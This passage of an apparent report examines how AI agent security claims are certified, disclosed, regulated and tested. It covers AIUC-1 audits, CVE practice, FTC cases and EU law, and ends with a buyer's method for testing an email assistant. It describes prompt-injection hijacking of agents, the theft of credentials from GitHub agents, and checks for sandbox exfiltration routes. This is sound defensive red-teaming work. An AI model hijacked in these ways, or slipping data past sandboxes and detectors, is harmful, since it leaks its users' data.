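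| HITRUST | The organization arranges red teaming or penetration testing | Before it deploys a new model or significantly changes its infrastructure, and at least yearly | The organization decides which results need action |

The requirement from HITRUST, a US certification body, suits AI products in one respect, because it ties testing to new models. With quarterly tests alone, a vendor that replaces its model the day after a test could run the new one for almost three months before the next test. AIUC also recommends in its filing that products be reassessed after a change of model, tools or permissions.

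The Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit that published *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, also runs the STAR Registry, a public list of companies' security and privacy controls. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies could also add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. Companies can also list self-assessments, so an entry doesn't by itself show that anyone outside the company has checked its controls.

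In October 2026, the AICPA joined with AIUC to offer a new certification, which they called the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud (2026), in *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The combination fills a gap, because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 tests the agent by attacking it, but it is less clear whether the review is independent.

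### Who controls the test

A test's independence depends on who pays for it, who chooses its scope, what access the tester gets, and who may block publication. These arrangements differ considerably between a penetration test that a vendor commissions, an evaluation by a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and an academic study. The table lists the usual arrangements, which a contract can change.

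| Question | Commissioned penetration test | Government institute | Academic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The vendor | Taxpayers | A university or research funder |
| Who chooses the scope? | The vendor, often with the tester's advice | The institute, within the access the developer allows | The researchers |
| What access does the tester get? | Often source code, documents and contact with engineers | Sometimes models that are not yet public | Usually what any customer gets |
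| Who may block publication? | The vendor | The institute, and the developer where their agreement allows it | Usually nobody, but a vendor can refuse access beforehand |

Testers with the best access are often the least independent. Meta paid for the reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing and gave the testers source code that no university team could have demanded. They found weaknesses that an outsider would probably have missed, and Meta let them publish. So a result isn't wrong just because the vendor paid for it. But buyers see only the reports that vendors choose to release, and vendors can also limit what is tested. The commissioned test of Claude Code, for instance, did not indicate that Rehberger's attack would work.

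Academics can publish their findings, but vendors may not take part in their tests. Most vendors of proprietary guardrails didn't take part in Palit and Woods's comparison, so it didn't cover their products.

AIUC-1 does poorly on the first two questions. The vendor pays and chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser thinks that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The scheme does better on access, because AIUC attacks the system that customers use. The vendor receives the full audit report and a badge, and can display the badge without publishing the report.

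Zeltser is more concerned about AIUC's own role. The company writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. It also helps the vendor fix gaps before testing the result, according to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. Schellman says it only assesses and gives no advice, which separates the audit from the repairs, but AIUC still tests fixes it helped make. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* adds that Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC, so a buyer may want to know how AIUC handles agents that run on Anthropic's models.

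Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* independently supports the general idea, arguing that developers should have to buy liability insurance because insurers would then stake their own capital on their judgement of the risk. The strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of each loss it pays itself and how much it earns from certificates. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can produce false confidence across many companies at once.

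### What a list of known flaws tells a buyer

A buyer can also look up reported flaws. Many have a CVE number, which scanning software uses to warn customers who run an affected version. A count of these numbers is a poor measure of a product's security. According to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), two speakers from the company Empirical Security argued at a July 2026 meeting that a higher volume does not automatically mean greater risk. One of them stressed that CVE is a naming program.

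A long list of reported vulnerabilities may reflect poor work or close scrutiny, and an empty one may mean that nobody has looked, so Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat a sparse record as an open question. The total is less useful than knowing how serious the flaws were, how quickly the vendor fixed them, and whether they keep appearing in the same place. For example, the repeated findings in Anthropic's GitHub workflow for Claude Code are more useful to a buyer than a count of flaws across all of Anthropic's products would be.

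### Flaws without a public number

A list of published vulnerabilities can also be short because the vendor fixed flaws without announcing them. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), published in The Register, reported that the researcher Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins had stolen access keys by hijacking three agents that work on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three vendors paid Guan a bounty, but none assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

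The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* gives more detail:

| Vendor | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and added to the security notes in its documentation |
| GitHub, which Microsoft owns | $500 | First dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce" |
| Google | Undisclosed | Published no advisory |

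GitHub's two reasons are hard to reconcile, since a company that knows about an issue can usually reproduce it. Vendors more often argue that such behavior comes with the product. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026), a study of AI vendors' bug bounty and disclosure policies, quotes this argument in its title. AWS took a similar position on the gap in Sandbox mode.

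The Next Web presents a better defence of the vendors, though it rejects the conclusion. A CVE is most useful when users can move to a repaired version, and a vendor may not have one because the remedies for prompt injection are only partial.

This defence is weak in Guan's cases, because customers can pin these tools to a specific version. Guan told Lyons that some users were still on a vulnerable version, and without a CVE their scanners could not detect it. A note in the documentation, like AWS's change of wording, does little to help existing users. Vendors can also assign CVEs to flaws of this kind. Underhill reports that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 after Novee's findings in Claude Code. Apple's server flaw has a CVE too.

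AI vendors now have a larger role in the CVE program. The day before Lyons's report, an official at CISA, which sponsors the program, said AI companies "should be better represented" in it (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). On 28 July 2026, Anthropic gained the authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own software and services, according to Callahan. This removes a practical obstacle to publishing those flaws, but it also means Anthropic decides first whether a report about its own product counts as a vulnerability.

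OpenAI and Anthropic also have temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the CVE Program anticipates more discoveries than the existing process was designed to handle. Within weeks, a product that one of these models has searched could have a much longer list of CVEs than a competitor that no model has searched.

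## Legal limits on security claims

The law limits what vendors may tell customers, though vendors can choose which audits to buy and which flaws to announce. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against a company for claims it can't support. From December 2027, many products sold in the EU will have to ship with secure settings. But vendors can use their contracts to disclaim much of what their marketing promises.

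### What the FTC has to show

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. The FTC restated this test in a proposed policy in July 2026 and said that AI products are not exempt, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

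A performance claim can break this rule if it is false or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. If a vendor advertises that its filter blocks 99% of attacks without ever having tested the filter, the claim is unsupported when the vendor publishes it, even if a later test confirms the figure.

The FTC's recent orders require "competent and reliable evidence", defined as tests, studies or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. There must also be enough evidence to meet the field's standards. Those standards are still unsettled for agent security, where the Frontier Model Forum says many issues have no standard benchmark. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) likewise describes the evidence standards for AI performance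 claims as still developing.

DLA Piper (2026) cites an FTC case over AI marketing services as a sign that the agency will act when deceptive AI claims harm businesses, not just individuals.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies markets its walk-through scanner, Evolv Express, as using AI to tell weapons from ordinary belongings. When the FTC sued the company in November 2024, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items without people having to empty their pockets, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

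The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had allegedly promised both good detection and few false alarms. AI guardrails involve the same trade-off between the two.

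A second charge concerned Evolv's claim that a report by a sports security centre was validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) says the complaint alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the centre's conferences. An AI vendor that commissions a test, helps edit the results and then calls the test independent risks a similar charge.

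Evolv agreed to a settlement, which a federal court approved on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs, test results or any other important aspect of performance unless it has competent and reliable evidence. This restriction covers all of Evolv's products.

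Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts within 60 days of receiving a notice. They had to have signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, and the order excluded any school or district that had:

- taken part in a trial of at least 30 days before buying
- bought 15 or more scanners
- bought and installed more scanners over 45 days after first using them

The first and third exclusions suggest that customers who had a chance to see how the scanners performed have a weaker case that advertising misled them.

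Schools that cancelled owed no further fees, but the order gave them no refunds. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the section of the Act under which the FTC sued has allowed orders about present and future conduct but not repayment. The commissioners disagreed about the right to cancel. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, supported it but placed it "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. Holyoak (2024) dissented because she thought it rewrote existing contracts.

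Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that Evolv's interim chief executive said he was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". His statement is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether that allegation was true.

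### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% or 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway built the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results online.

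The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text, but Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the best accuracy in the students' tests was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

The FTC called the 53% an "accuracy rate" when it announced the case, but it is the model's recall, the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flagged. If both figures came from one evenly split test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of human-written texts, while a coin toss would flag half. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for AI-written text but not for the tool as a whole. The claimed 98% was still far above any published result on the text that customers cared about.

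The final order of August 2025, the FTC's *Decision and Order*, bars Workado from making claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has adequate evidence. It adds that the evidence must be timely, which would matter for any vendor that replaces its model every few months. Workado also has to keep records that explain:

- how it avoided overlap between training data and test data
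- what the test data contained, and in what proportions
- why that data suits the way customers will use the product
- how many items of each kind the product classified correctly and incorrectly

The order binds only Workado, but checking guardrail vendors' figures against the list would expose most of the weaknesses in those figures, such as familiar test prompts and unrealistic mixes of attacks and harmless text.

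Customers won't necessarily see these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement on its website about the evidence. The final order doesn't include this requirement, though it still mentions the provision by name. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined because it considered the existing terms sufficient.

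Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, although it acknowledged making the 98% claim in the notice it had to email to subscribers. The settlement included no payment. According to Crowell & Moring in 2025, each violation of the order could cost up to $53,088.

### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies sells AI software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. Texas investigated the claim under its consumer protection law and settled with the company in September 2024.

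To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries has a severe error, a company would have to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on what the company counted as "severe".

The settlement addresses the second problem by requiring Pieces to clearly disclose what its measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. This rule would help buyers of AI security products if it were adopted more widely, because they often see an "attack success rate" without being told whether it counts attempts or tasks.

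Texas described the advertised error rate only as "likely inaccurate" and said the claims "may have violated" the law. Pieces denied any violation, told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately, and complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The case shows what a regulator was prepared to challenge, but it doesn't establish the software's actual error rate.

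### How far the precedents reach

None of these three cases involved an attack on an AI platform. The closest precedent is the FTC's case against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software. The company claimed that a photo or video image couldn't fool its software, and the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The final order of January 2025 bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy and efficacy. Holding a photo up to a camera is a simple attack, so the FTC's reasoning could also apply to a vendor that says hidden instructions can't hijack its agent.

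The IntelliVision case also shows how regulators can use independent tests. The company had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. In another *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson notes that the software was not among the top hundred algorithms tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AI agents have no official ranking of this kind, so a claim that one is the most secure would be harder to refute.

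Nobody appears to have brought a public enforcement case over an AI agent's resistance to prompt injection. The FTC might still bring one, since it continues to pursue companies that make false statements about what their AI can do. Holland & Knight (2026) describes this as half of a "dual approach" in which the FTC also brings fewer cases about the actual capabilities of AI products.

The precedents give vendors an incentive to be vague. Regulators acted against Workado and Pieces over precise figures, while phrases such as "enterprise-grade" carry little legal risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a vendor to delete its detection rate, which would leave buyers with less information. It would be better to publish the figure with its test conditions, as the Texas settlement requires Pieces to do.

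### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). According to an unnamed source quoted in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), each demand is more than 50 pages long, and the FTC is seeking marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

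The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before it decides whether to sue, and it had announced no findings against either company by early December. The inquiry could reach security claims because the FTC requested marketing materials. But the FTC also asked OpenAI for its advertising in an earlier investigation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, so the request alone is not a sign that the agency has found a false claim. The incidents behind the current inquiry also include unreleased models that hacked websites during testing, which is a separate issue from whether a customer's agent resists hostile emails.

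On the day the FTC sent the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. Curi mentions harm to users, including children, but not the chatbot's resistance to attack.

### The EU's rule on default settings

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* regulates products as well as how companies describe them. Annex I requires products to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the annex does not list which settings count as secure.

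The only stated exception is for a "tailor-made product", where the manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise. On a natural reading, this covers software built for one customer but not a standard coding agent that the customer has only configured.

The Act doesn't repeat CISA's rule against charging extra for secure settings, although it generally requires free security updates. Several of its other requirements also bear on AI agents:

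| Requirement | What it could mean for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Record relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for the user | Logging that is off until the customer turns it on would be hard to justify |
| Limit the ways in and the effects of an incident | The agent starts with few connected accounts and permissions |
| Tell users how changes to the product can affect data security | The instructions explain the risk of turning on network access |
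| Publish information about fixed vulnerabilities | A vendor could not fix a flaw and stay silent indefinitely |

The annex also requires products to have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when they go on sale, again subject to the risk assessment. Read literally, this might exclude every agent that is open to prompt injection. However, in its guidance of 27 July 2026, the European Commission accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate all risk but says they must reduce what remains to an acceptable level, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the available safeguards can't do that, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a vendor might have to ship an email agent that can draft messages but not send them.

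The guidance also says that manufacturers must check whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeat the same tests mechanically. This should count against a vendor whose tests rely on an old, fixed list of attacks. The guidance is not binding, though national authorities will probably follow it.

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, including the one on default settings, apply from 11 December 2027. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

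### Which AI services the Act covers

The Act covers software that a manufacturer supplies to users to run on their side. Software that runs only on the vendor's servers usually falls outside it. But the Act also covers "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Applied to AI, these rules suggest the following:

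| Product | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that people use only through a website | Usually outside |
| Installed agent whose maker also runs the model | Inside, probably including the model service |
| Installed agent that uses another company's model | The agent is inside, but the position of the model service is less clear |
| Sandbox or guardrail sold purely as an online service | Usually outside |

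As a result, legal protection for the same model can depend on how it is used. A coding agent on a developer's laptop would need a secure default configuration, while the same vendor's browser-only version might not. AWS's Code Interpreter, which runs on AWS's systems, would probably also fall outside the Act if AWS sells it as a stand-alone service.

A free, open-source agent is not necessarily exempt. Under the guidance, free software counts as a commercial product if the supplier uses it to earn money from other products or services. For example, a vendor might offer a free coding tool that needs a paid model subscription.

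### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own security rule in Article 15, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. A general office assistant or coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can be attacked. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would probably count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks such as tampered training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden line in a CV is an example of such an input. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate.

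Some products will fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. Orrick reports that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the two laws apply together.

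Article 15 of the AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. On the proposed dates, Article 15 would apply to recruitment systems nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect. Buyers should confirm the date for their type of system before relying on Article 15.

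### What contracts do to claims

A customer who loses data because a product fell short of its description usually has to rely on the contract. Four kinds of clause largely determine how much legal protection the description gives the customer, although their effect varies between countries and US states.

**Warranties.** A warranty is a promise in the contract that the product will meet a stated standard. Software vendors often promise only that the product will work substantially as its documentation describes, so the exact wording of the documentation matters. Under such a warranty, a customer could have argued that AWS's Sandbox mode did not match the earlier description, "no external access", but not that it fell short of the later one, "limited external network access". Many contracts also let the vendor revise the documentation during the term.

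A vendor may supply the product "as is" and disclaim every promise not written in the contract, including those the law would otherwise imply. Vendors of AI products may add that outputs can be wrong and that the customer must check them.

A liability cap limits how much the vendor pays if it breaks the contract, often to the fees for the previous 12 months. If a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent and a leak costs it $2 million, it could recover at most 3% of that loss under such a cap. Some contracts set a higher cap for data breaches, and many legal systems don't let a vendor limit its liability for fraud.

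An entire-agreement clause states that the written contract contains everything the parties agreed to. It can exclude promises made on a product page or by a salesperson, in which case a sentence such as "stop worrying about managing risk" would give the customer no contractual right. Some contracts also have the customer confirm that it did not rely on any statement outside the contract.

The customer may still have a claim for misrepresentation. Ferguson's statement on Evolv describes the traditional rule that a customer who signed because of a vendor's important false statement may cancel the contract and recover what it paid. The Evolv order gave the schools less than that. But the customer has to prove that the vendor's statement was false and that it relied on the statement, which is difficult if the statement was vague or the contract says the customer did not rely on it.

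These clauses do not bind the FTC, which can still challenge an advertisement. A disclaimer deep in the terms of service is also unlikely to stop a clear but false headline from being deceptive.

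## How a buyer or auditor can test a claim

A buyer should test an important security claim before signing, because the contract may exclude much of what the vendor promised in its marketing. Suppose a company is considering buying its staff an email assistant that the vendor sells as "secure by default against prompt injection". The assistant summarises incoming mail, drafts and sends replies, opens files in a connected folder, and runs short programs in a sandbox to analyse spreadsheets.

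### Rewriting the claim

Nobody can test the vendor's claim as it stands, because it names neither an attacker nor an outcome. The company first has to fill in five details:

| Detail | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2 on the Business plan, with the model in use on the day of the test |
| Settings | As shipped, with one mailbox and one folder connected |
| Attacker | An outsider who can email staff and has studied the product, but can't log in to the company's account |
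| Forbidden outcome | Data from the mailbox or folder reaches an outside server or address without an employee's approval |
| Maximum rate | 1% of tasks in which the assistant reads one hostile email |

The company should ask the vendor to agree to this wording before the test. Otherwise, the vendor can object to a bad result by saying it meant something else.

The maximum attack success rate depends on how much harm the company can accept. If staff receive 100 hostile emails a year and 1% of them cause a leak, the company will have about one leak a year, which may be too many.

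The statement also has to include the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Their example of an invalid comparison is a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Similarly, a success rate for single emails is not comparable to a rate for the best of 50 emails. The company therefore needs a second statement for a persistent attacker, such as "a skilled tester with 500 tries does not get any data out".

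### Permission and settings

The tester needs written permission from the vendor, because attacking a hosted service without it may breach the terms of use and, in many countries, the law. The permission should specify the accounts, dates and methods, an emergency contact, and what the tester must do if another customer's data appears. If the vendor rents its model or servers from another company, that company's rules may apply too.

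The tester then records the version, the plan, the model and every setting that affects security, including network and file access, approvals, connected accounts, memory and logging. The tester should record these again at the end. If the vendor changed the model during testing, the results cover two products and the tester should report them separately.

A buyer can test the assistant in two rounds. The first uses a new account with the product as shipped, because that is what "secure by default" refers to. The second uses the settings the company plans to use. Neelou and colleagues also recommend assessing each agent twice, because the purchasing department often approves one configuration and the security team inherits another. If the assistant fails as shipped but passes as configured, the vendor's claim is false, though the company may still be able to use the product safely. If it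 passes as shipped but fails as configured, one of the company's own changes is probably responsible.

### Dummy data and a visible result

The tester fills a test mailbox and folder with invented documents and sets up an outside server and mailbox. For each trial, the tester puts a new fake account number in one document and nowhere else. An attack succeeds if that number arrives at the outside server or mailbox, and the tester can tell from the number which trial caused the leak.

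Searching for the exact number is more reliable than asking another AI model to read the assistant's answers and judge whether the attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues describe such judges as often highly imperfect stand-ins for the outcome that matters. An exact search would miss an encoded or reworded number, so the tester should also investigate any unexpected message or connection.

When Chen and colleagues attacked browser agents, they also defined success before trying each attack and restored the test environment to the same starting point before every attempt. For the email assistant, restoring the environment means clearing its memory as well as its mailbox, because text from one attack could otherwise affect the next.

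The tester should also record how far each failed attack got. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant much like this one. Participants had to make the assistant send a particular message. The first phase produced these results:

| Stage reached | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Participant submitted the email | 370,724 |
| Assistant retrieved it | About 362,000 |
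| Defences did not detect it | About 180,000 |
| Assistant used its email tool | About 7,200 |
| The message had the right address | About 6,100 |
| The message also had the right content | About 3,000 |

Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely. In about 21,400 other cases, the assistant produced exactly the message the attacker wanted, and the attack failed only because a detector flagged it. A tester who recorded only complete successes would not learn how much the product's security depended on the detector, which matters if the vendor later replaces the detector or the customer turns it off.

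### Harmless tasks alongside the attacks

The tester also has to measure how well the assistant handles harmless mail. The simplest method is to run each task twice, once with an email that contains the hostile text and once with the same email without it. Chen and colleagues built their web pages in pairs like this. The tester records how often the assistant blocks a harmless email, how often it finishes the task, and how many approval requests the user has to answer.

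Ordinary emails are full of instructions, such as "please send me the invoice by Friday". Abdelnabi and colleagues found that detectors that look only at the text could not reliably distinguish such requests from attacks. The harmless test emails should therefore resemble the company's own mail, including requests for documents and payments.

A tester should report counts as well as percentages, because a percentage alone doesn't show how many cases were tested. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) includes both kinds of figure. In the first test, the security company DeepKeep attacked a travel assistant that Milliman, a consulting firm, had built for the purpose. DeepKeep used only the assistant's public endpoint, had no access to the code, and reported nine findings. Milliman then tested DeepKeep's own filter on incoming user messages. The filter blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate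 requests. The target was less than 10% for both missed attacks and false alarms.

Milliman doesn't give the number of attack prompts. With 50, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%, so the filter might well miss more than 10% of attacks. With 500, the range would be about 92% to 96%, and the filter would meet the target for attacks of that kind. DeepKeep also sells the filter, so a buyer would want someone else to choose the attacks.

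### Fixed attacks first, then an adaptive tester

A fixed test set is cheap to run, repeatable, and quick to expose a weak product. It should cover the forms in which the assistant receives text, such as plain messages, formatted messages, attachments and calendar invitations. It should also mix languages, because in 24.4% of the pairs Chen and colleagues collected, the hostile text shared no language with the page around it.

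As with guardrails, good results on a familiar test set can mislead. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks but 32% on attacks from the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues. For GPT-5, the rate was at most 0.2% on several earlier agent benchmarks but 22.8% on the contest attacks.

The second stage therefore uses an adaptive tester. The contest gives an idea of how many tries a successful attack can take. Among teams that eventually succeeded, the average number of failed submissions before the first success depended on the defence:

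| Detector | Average tries before the first success |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 |
| TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal signals | 159 |
| Language model asked to judge the email | 506 |

With a limit of 100 tries, many testers would have given up trying to beat the third detector and reported that it withstood their attacks. The averages also don't show the large differences between teams, and they leave out teams that never succeeded.

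The company might pay for three testers who work separately, each with two days and 500 tries. The report should state these numbers, what the testers knew about the product, and what they could see after each attempt. Based on its own experiments, the US standards institute NIST similarly recommends adaptive tests and repeated attempts, and suggests examining results for each task as well as the average. An assistant with a low overall attack success rate may still leak data nearly every time it handles a particular kind of attachment.

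### Checking the sandbox from both sides

If the vendor also says that the sandbox is "isolated", the tester should list every route out and check each one. For each check, a harmless test program inside the sandbox tries to use the route while the tester watches the other end.

| Route | Check from inside | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Direct internet connection | Request a page from the tester's server | Read the server's log |
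| Address lookup | Look up a name that the tester controls | Read the log of lookups for that name |
| Permitted storage service | Save a dummy file to a second test account | Look for the file in that account |
| Credentials | Look for keys or passwords | Check what those credentials allow, within the agreed scope |
| Other sessions | Leave a marked file and end the session | Look for it from a new session and a second test account |
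| The assistant's own tools | Ask it to send a dummy record by email | Check the outside mailbox |

The tester should check both the program's output and the server's log, because a program may report an error even though its request got out. An empty log is meaningless if the server was not working, so the tester should first contact the server from an ordinary computer. If direct connections fail, the tester still needs to try other routes, as the gap in AWS's Sandbox mode shows.

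The tester should repeat the checks in each network mode, because a stricter-sounding mode may leave open a route that another mode closes.

### Open tools and their limits

Free tools can save the tester a lot of work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted. NIST has published its own version of AgentDojo, called *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Abdelnabi and colleagues released their contest platform and its 208,095 distinct attacks.

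| Tool | What it offers | Limit for this test |
|---|---|---|
| garak, from Nvidia | Prepared probes for a model, with detectors that score its answers | A harmful answer is not the same as a leaked file |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | A framework for running many attacks systematically | The tester still has to build a realistic mailbox and define success |
| Promptfoo | Tests that the user describes in a configuration file | It belongs, or will belong, to a company that sells agents |
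| CyberSecEval, from Meta | A broad set of cybersecurity tests for language models | It doesn't cover this product's permissions and settings |
| AgentDojo-Inspect, from NIST | Simulated tasks with attacks that try to hijack the agent | The standard attacks are fixed, and developers know them |
| LLMail-Inject | Attacks that people wrote against an email assistant | Nearly all aim at one action, sending an email |

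OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source version, and Promptfoo promised to keep supporting models from many providers. Anyone can inspect the open code, so buyers need not avoid the tool because of the purchase, but those testing an OpenAI product should also use a second tool.

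None of these tools can certify the email assistant. They supply attacks and record results, but the tester decides whether those attacks suit the claim. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on a draft until 31 March 2026.

### How many trials are enough

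Suppose the assistant resists all n attacks in the fixed set. If the trials are independent, the upper 95% bound on its true failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of no successes falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Result | What it supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 100 trials | A rate below about 3% |
| 0 in 300 | Below 1% |
| 0 in 600 | Below 0.5% |
| 0 in 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
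| 4 in 200 | A rate between about 0.8% and 5% |

The observed rate in the last row is 2%, but the range includes 1%, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. The company needs more trials.

The range in the last row comes from the Wilson method. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method or a Bayesian one for small tests. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, would give 0.1% to 3.9%. When no attacks succeed, that formula gives a range of zero width, wrongly implying that the test proved the product never fails.

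The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because a tester who keeps running trials until the result looks good can pass almost any product. A small test can also unfairly fail a product that meets the vendor's claim. An assistant with a true attack success rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit, but it has only about a 22% chance of resisting all 300 attacks. In a test of 2,000 attacks, up to 12 successful attacks would still support "below 1%", and the same assistant would pass about 79% of the time.

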